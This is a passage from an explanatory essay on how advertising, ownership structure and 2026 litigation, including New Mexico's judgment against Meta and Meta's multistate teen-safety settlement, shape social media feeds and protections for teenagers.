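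Zuckerberg's share of the votes = 3.5 billion / (3.5 billion + 2.2 billion) ≈ 61%

Other insiders' ten-vote shares would reduce this a little, but he had firm majority control. Shareholders who disliked the 2018 changes could sell, but they could not dismiss him or make him reverse the changes. Shareholders who wanted more attention to mental health in 2022 could not outvote him either. A founder with this much power can wait years for a reform to pay off or ignore investors who ask for one.

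Zuckerberg still has money at stake, and lost $15.9 billion on paper on the day of the July 2018 fall. But the owner of a private company also becomes poorer when its prospects worsen, even without a daily share price to show it. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog essay, courts usually allow controlling owners to pursue their own aims, as long as they don't take an unfair share of the money. Among people who run large platforms, a founder in Zuckerberg's position is one of the least able to blame investors.

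Although Twitter had ordinary shares with one vote each, it told shareholders in 2018 that it was putting "health initiatives" ahead of product changes that might increase use. Forrester's *The Facebook And Twitter Q2 Earnings Story* quotes the letter and reports that Twitter had begun to remove tens of millions of spam accounts. Musk took the company private in October 2022. Four months later, Milli and colleagues found that its ranked feed contained much more anger than a chronological one. The study shows that the problem remained after Twitter went private, but it can't show that private ownership made the feed worse, because Twitter's engineers had built most of that ranking while the company was still listed.

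Private owners can also need money urgently. Musk's purchase left Twitter with about $13 billion of debt, and interest on that debt is due even if a reform is not yet profitable. But a rich private owner can tolerate losses that a hired chief executive could not justify to shareholders. The effect on users depends on how the owner uses that freedom.

The stock market is harder to blame in TikTok's case, because TikTok became a giant under a private company, ByteDance. Meta gave up some advertising revenue to copy TikTok's video feed, which suggests that a listed company can be patient when its managers see a threat. American plaintiffs have accused TikTok, like Meta, Snap and YouTube, of designing its app to be addictive. TikTok has settled some of these claims, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. Allegations and settlements don't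 prove that the companies' apps are equally harmful, but private ownership did not keep TikTok from competing for attention.

A company could also change its directors' duty by becoming a Delaware public-benefit corporation. They would then have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Such a company can still list its shares. Zuckerberg probably has enough votes to convert Meta if its board agrees.

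Becoming a public-benefit corporation would make it safer for directors to choose a less profitable feed, but wouldn't require them to. The duty to balance stockholders' interests with those of others is vague, and only stockholders can sue to enforce it, so a teenager harmed by the app could not rely on it. Bluesky is a public-benefit corporation, but it is small and doesn't depend on advertising, so it doesn't show how such a company would behave if it earned $60 billion a quarter from advertising.

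### What the listing adds

Facebook was a private start-up when it worsened students' mental health, and it already sold advertising and ranked its feed before it joined the stock market in 2012. Taking a platform private changes none of the quantities in the revenue formula, and rival apps still take just as much of its users' time. Advertising and competition therefore explain most of the pressure that people attribute to the listing.

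A listing probably makes companies less patient. In the earlier example, a harmful feed earned more for almost four years before the harmless one overtook it. A chief executive who has large share grants but no controlling stake, and who must publish results every three months, may not hold out that long. This applies least to Meta, where one person holds most of the votes. Pinterest, which is also listed, changed its ranking and kept growing, so reform is possible even under this pressure.

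Leaving the stock market would also make it harder for the public to see how a platform profits from its feed. Listed companies must publish their revenue and explain large changes in it, which lets outsiders calculate how much Meta earns from a minute of users' attention. A private platform could make the same decisions about its feed and disclose much less about what it earned from them.

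## What courts and regulators have ordered, and what they left alone

Courts can bind a private company as easily as a listed one. In 2026, American courts began to rule on how social media companies design their products. Two juries found against Meta in March, and one of them also found against YouTube. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay for the treatment of young people. Less than three weeks later, Meta reached an agreement with most American states to restrict teenagers' use of its apps.

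### Two cases that Meta lost

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The plaintiff, K.G.M., said addiction to their platforms had damaged her mental health. She had settled with TikTok and Snap before the trial. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called it the first product liability case against any of them to go to trial.

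At the pace of its latest quarter, Meta takes in $6 million from advertisers about every 13 minutes, so the award matters more as a guide to what later cases might cost than for its size. In the earlier hypothetical liability example, damages of $6 million a case would cancel the company's gain from harmful posts if one in 32 seriously injured users won. But nobody can tell from one verdict how often plaintiffs will win or whether other juries will award as much.

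A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. The jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. For comparison, about 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month in early 2024.

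The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then held a second trial without a jury to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right everybody shares. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that he ruled against Meta on 6 August.

Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could make the owner stop the emissions and repair existing damage, but could not close the factory or obstruct its production. Biedscheid agreed. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and ads as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He also wanted to remove the harm without making Meta's platforms "non-competitive or unfeasible". The comparison fits ranking poorly, because the same predictions can select both the posts a teenager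 enjoys and the ones that keep them awake.

Much of the evidence came from inside Meta. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a May 2020 presentation with a diagram in which fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions, and so to less time spent. An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use over a week, and that 7.4% used it late at night. A third, from June 2023, described ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta could choose other goals by giving safety more weight, asking users more often what they value, and measuring that value over longer periods.

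Some of the harm had little to do with time spent, and a time limit doesn't stop software from introducing a child to a predatory adult. Meta's tests in June 2019 found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. In 2020 an employee wrote that People You May Know, a feature that suggests contacts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

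Meta's experts said that studies had not definitively established that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid instead considered the evidence as a whole. It included an estimate, based partly on survey data, that 21% of New Mexican children with a mental health problem would not have had it without social media. The deactivation experiments give reason to distrust estimates of this kind. But he concluded that harm was highly probable even without such percentages, and he needed to find only that Meta had contributed substantially to it. It was no defence that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram, or that many children in New Mexico face other hardships.

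Meta also relied on Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Biedscheid rejected this defence because the state had sued over design features rather than users' posts. The highest court in Massachusetts had ruled in April that Section 230 did not block that state's design claims against Meta.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalty. The fund includes $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he based the amount on a shorter period because he could order Meta to address only existing harm and risks.

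The judge also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, restricted AI chatbots and required warnings on the platforms, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The time limit averages about three hours a day, but because it is monthly, a teenager could still spend a whole night on Instagram. The safeguards would protect only children in New Mexico. Meta has no deadline for introducing them and says it will appeal.

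### What Meta agreed to change for teenagers

The trial of other states' claims began in California on 18 August. Meta and the attorneys general signed an agreement a week later. On 26 August the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, entered it as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as an order, and it took effect the next day. PPC Land found the 26 August date on the signed order, though some accounts, including one in Fortune on 28 August, describe the deal as still awaiting her approval.

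Meta must pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, including $459 million for separate complaints about privacy. Each of the ten main instalments is about $1.17 billion, which Meta earns from advertising in less than two days. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the total, including payments that depend on its rivals, at about $18 billion, but the payment schedule adds up to $17.2 billion.

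The table shows what people under 18 in the participating states will get if nobody changes their settings.

| Feature | Default for under-18s | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined | A parent can relax the limit |
| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 am, except to messages and settings | A parent can lift the block |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 pm to 7 am, and from 8 am to 3 pm on school days | A parent can adjust the school hours |
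| Like counts | Hidden | A parent can restore them |
| Ranking | Meta's usual personalised feed | The teenager or a parent can choose a chronological feed |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager or a parent can turn it off |
| Infinite scroll | On | The judgment requires no option |

The judgment therefore sets strong defaults for time, notifications and like counts, but leaves ranking and autoplay to individual choice. In Meta's earlier test, very few users hid like counts when they had to do it themselves. A larger share of teenagers will probably choose the chronological feed, because Meta must offer it within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days afterwards, unless the teenager turns off the reminders. Meta is not allowed to preselect an answer. Even so, most teenagers will probably keep a feed that Meta ranks for engagement.

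Once a teenager has used up the daily limit of two hours, making that feed more absorbing earns Meta nothing more from them that day. Until then, Meta's incentive is as strong as before, because it still profits if someone who meant to stop after 40 minutes stays for another 80. Most teenagers in the earlier study of phone records would never have reached the limit.

Messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit, so a teenager who has spent two hours on short clips can then watch a 25-minute video. Meta isn't allowed to suggest longer videos when the limit takes effect, and short clips joined together to reach 22 minutes aren't exempt. But PPC Land points out that Meta now has a reason to move teenagers towards longer videos, where it can keep showing them ads.

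Other gaps depend on families. Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways round the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't monitor their accounts, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The time limits depend little on attentive parents, because they stay in place until a parent relaxes them. The feed and autoplay options are weaker, since they do nothing unless somebody chooses them. Meta must also look for second accounts and count their use towards the same two hours. A law scholar interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects a determined teenager to find a way round this.

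Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, think the agreement leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact. The terms fit that description better than the one given by Cecilia Kang, a *New York Times* reporter, who said the agreement "strikes at the heart of Meta's business". Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes in *Meta's $18 billion settlement* (2026) that the default feed is unchanged. Adults keep their feeds, notifications and unlimited hours, and will notice the agreement mainly when Meta checks their age.

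### Money for binding Meta's rivals

Meta will pay about $5 billion more, and accept stricter limits, if its main competitors take on equivalent duties.

| | First phase | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap all join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Meta's total payment | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.2 billion |

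Competitors can join by settling with the states, by coming under a law with similar requirements, or by adopting the measures voluntarily and having an auditor certify them. They must also check users' ages as strictly as Meta does and accept at least five years of audits. The states receive Meta's extra payments only if competitors with annual profits above $10 billion have to pay at least as much. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, defended the wider aim in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), calling the harm "an industry-wide problem".

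The second phase would be stricter for some teenagers than for others. Someone who uses only Instagram would lose half their time, while someone who splits two hours evenly between the two apps would notice no change in the daytime. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat also allowed an hour each, a teenager could still spend five hours a day on the five apps. Separate one-hour limits would therefore affect fewer teenagers than the single two-hour allowance in the study of phone records. The night block would be harder to avoid because it would apply to every large platform during the same hours.

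Within hours of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote Meta's argument that the measures "will only be truly effective" if they do. In its own summary, Meta claims that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". Evidence from Meta's antitrust case doesn't fully support this claim, because adults who cut back spent most of the freed time outside the large social apps. Teenagers locked out of Instagram at midnight might switch more often, since they haven't chosen to stop.

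The offer to pay more doesn't show that competition for teenagers is fierce. The extra $5 billion comes to about $500 million a year, or 0.2% of Meta's advertising revenue at its latest pace. Leaving aside what Meta would lose under the stricter limits, the payment would be worthwhile if binding its competitors protected slightly more revenue than that. Meta may also expect never to pay. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the condition was likely to be met, since the other companies weren't parties to the case. The two sides replied that several states were already suing those companies or considering laws.

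Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for children's safety online, told Bansal and Hendrix that the clause could give Meta leverage over its competitors. She also agreed with Meta that one company acting voluntarily isn't enough, and asked why it took a court case to get Meta to say so.

Under the agreement, if a participating state later gives TikTok, YouTube or Snap easier terms on time limits, age checks or accountability, it must adjust Meta's terms to match. If Meta accepts stricter limits in any other state within two years, the participating states get them too.

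TikTok's settlement with Alabama may be the first test of these clauses. TikTok signed it in September 2026, about a month after Meta's deal, and agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, the lawyer Daphne Keller (2026) finds that TikTok's product commitments are weak compared with Meta's, although some use identical wording. Because Alabama had already settled with Meta, giving TikTok gentler terms might oblige the state to relax Meta's duties there.

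Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The payments give a state a financial reason to prefer Meta's version of the rules to a better one. They don't prove that the officials are acting for the money, since Bonta and others were pursuing the whole industry anyway. Texas settled with Meta separately for $1 billion. Florida, which is still suing, accused the other states of settling for "peanuts".

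### Objections to making rules by settlement

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. An article in Lawfare describes the Meta settlement as "jawboning", in which officials press a company to restrict speech that they couldn't lawfully restrict themselves. Keller argues that states can use a private agreement to impose terms that a court might strike down if they were passed as a law, and that the people it affects, including children, have no chance to challenge it. Gonzalez Rogers mentioned receiving the document at 6 am and entered the judgment later that day, so outsiders had almost no time to object. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose analysis Keller recommends, considers the settlement a bad deal for teenagers and all other users.

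In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) replies that a voluntary settlement gives neither side everything it wanted and rarely satisfies advocacy groups. This is a better reply to people who wanted tougher terms than to Keller, because the users whose speech is at stake didn't take part in the compromise.

Supporters have a good reply where a term applies regardless of what a post says, as the night block does. On 5 August another federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, which would make rules about ranking easier to defend if higher courts agree. But Meta also promised to keep interrupting repeated exposure to certain posts that are harmless on their own, including posts about fitness achievements, nutrition and experiences of mental distress. That promise depends on what the posts say. A teenager who finds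 comfort in reading about someone else's depression could lose that comfort, much as users became lonelier when a browser extension hid toxic posts.

The privacy objection also concerns adults, because Meta must assess the age of every user in the participating states to apply the limits. If it hasn't assessed someone within 14 days of their opening an account, it will treat them as a teenager. Meta must delete data it collects only to check age once that data is no longer needed. A year after the judgment took effect, commercial age checks must not mistake more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15, or 10% of those aged 16 and 17, for adults. These targets don't limit how many adults Meta wrongly restricts, so Meta could meet them by treating more young-looking adults as children. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticises the agreement for neglecting the trade-off between accuracy and adults'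 access to features.

Critics also fear that rules negotiated by a large company will suit large companies. Under an unusual provision in the agreement, a new platform counts as a competitor only after four months with at least 5 million American teenage users who spend an average of half an hour a day on it. Until then it can grow without the same limits, which protects small firms but gives teenagers a less restricted alternative. Once it meets that threshold, the agreement's stricter second phase could lapse until the new platform joins.

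Some critics object that the settlement does too little. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that it relies on parents to police their children when companies should design safer products. Most of the terms expire in 2036, and the first-phase time limits last only five years unless the competitors join. The Knight-Georgetown Institute thinks legislation aimed at the main causes of harm could last longer.

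### Europe and Australia

The European Commission is pursuing Meta under the Digital Services Act, which also covers adults. In April 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had failed to keep out children under 13. In July it also preliminarily found that the design of both apps is addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $15 billion for Meta at the pace of its latest quarter.

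PPC Land notes that the American judgment deals with three of these four features, but only for teenagers. On autoplay and recommendations, it only offers a choice. A final European decision could go further by requiring changes to infinite scroll or to adults' feeds. A fine alone would be easier for Meta to bear, since it would be close to what Meta has already agreed to pay the American states.

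Australia went further on age but did less about design. Its law, in force since December 2025, requires large platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that, in about seven months of enforcement, it had removed access to 756,000 accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. This shows that Meta has acted on the law, but not how many children stopped using social media, because one child may have had several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones or evaded the checks.

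Researchers also can't tell from the number of closed accounts whether Haidt, Rausch and Iyer were right to call the policy a success in July. They would need to know whether children sleep more, feel better or see more of their friends than they would have without the law. The Australian rule is a promising case to study because whole classes lose their accounts at once, although some children may find another app or a way back in.

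### When the effects of Meta's terms could appear

Nobody can yet measure the American judgment's effect on teenagers, because its main deadlines are still to come. In late December 2026, Meta must begin interrupting teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and must offer the chronological feed. The general deadline for the other product changes, including the daily limit and the night block, is late February 2027. Age checks for all users follow in August 2027, so teenagers who have given Meta an adult birth date may escape the limits for several months.

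The interruptions could produce the most useful data, since pauses may help distinguish compulsive visits from satisfying ones. Meta must give an independent auditor figures on how well the interruptions work, with separate results for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day. But heavy users who continue after an interruption may be satisfied, or may have learned to dismiss the message.

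The auditor will publish only a summary of each report. If the first reporting year starts with the auditor's term in late October 2026, the first final report would come in about January 2028, after drafts and comments. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is unlikely to see the underlying data. The auditor could also certify that every block works without finding out whether users feel better. Arturo Béjar, a former safety leader at Meta who testified against it, wants independent measurements of the harm young people experience.

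Outside researchers could start sooner by comparing changes in teenagers' sleep in participating states with changes in Florida, where the terms don't apply. The study of Facebook's arrival compared colleges in the same way. The researchers would first need to check that Meta had not introduced the same limits in Florida.

They should also concentrate on heavy users. Suppose the daily limit affects 7.7% of teenagers, as in the study of phone records, and improves their well-being by 0.2 standard deviations. The average improvement among all teenagers would be only about 0.015 standard deviations, and a simple comparison would need about 66,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If researchers could identify beforehand which teenagers used Meta's apps for more than two hours a day, about 400 in each group would be enough.
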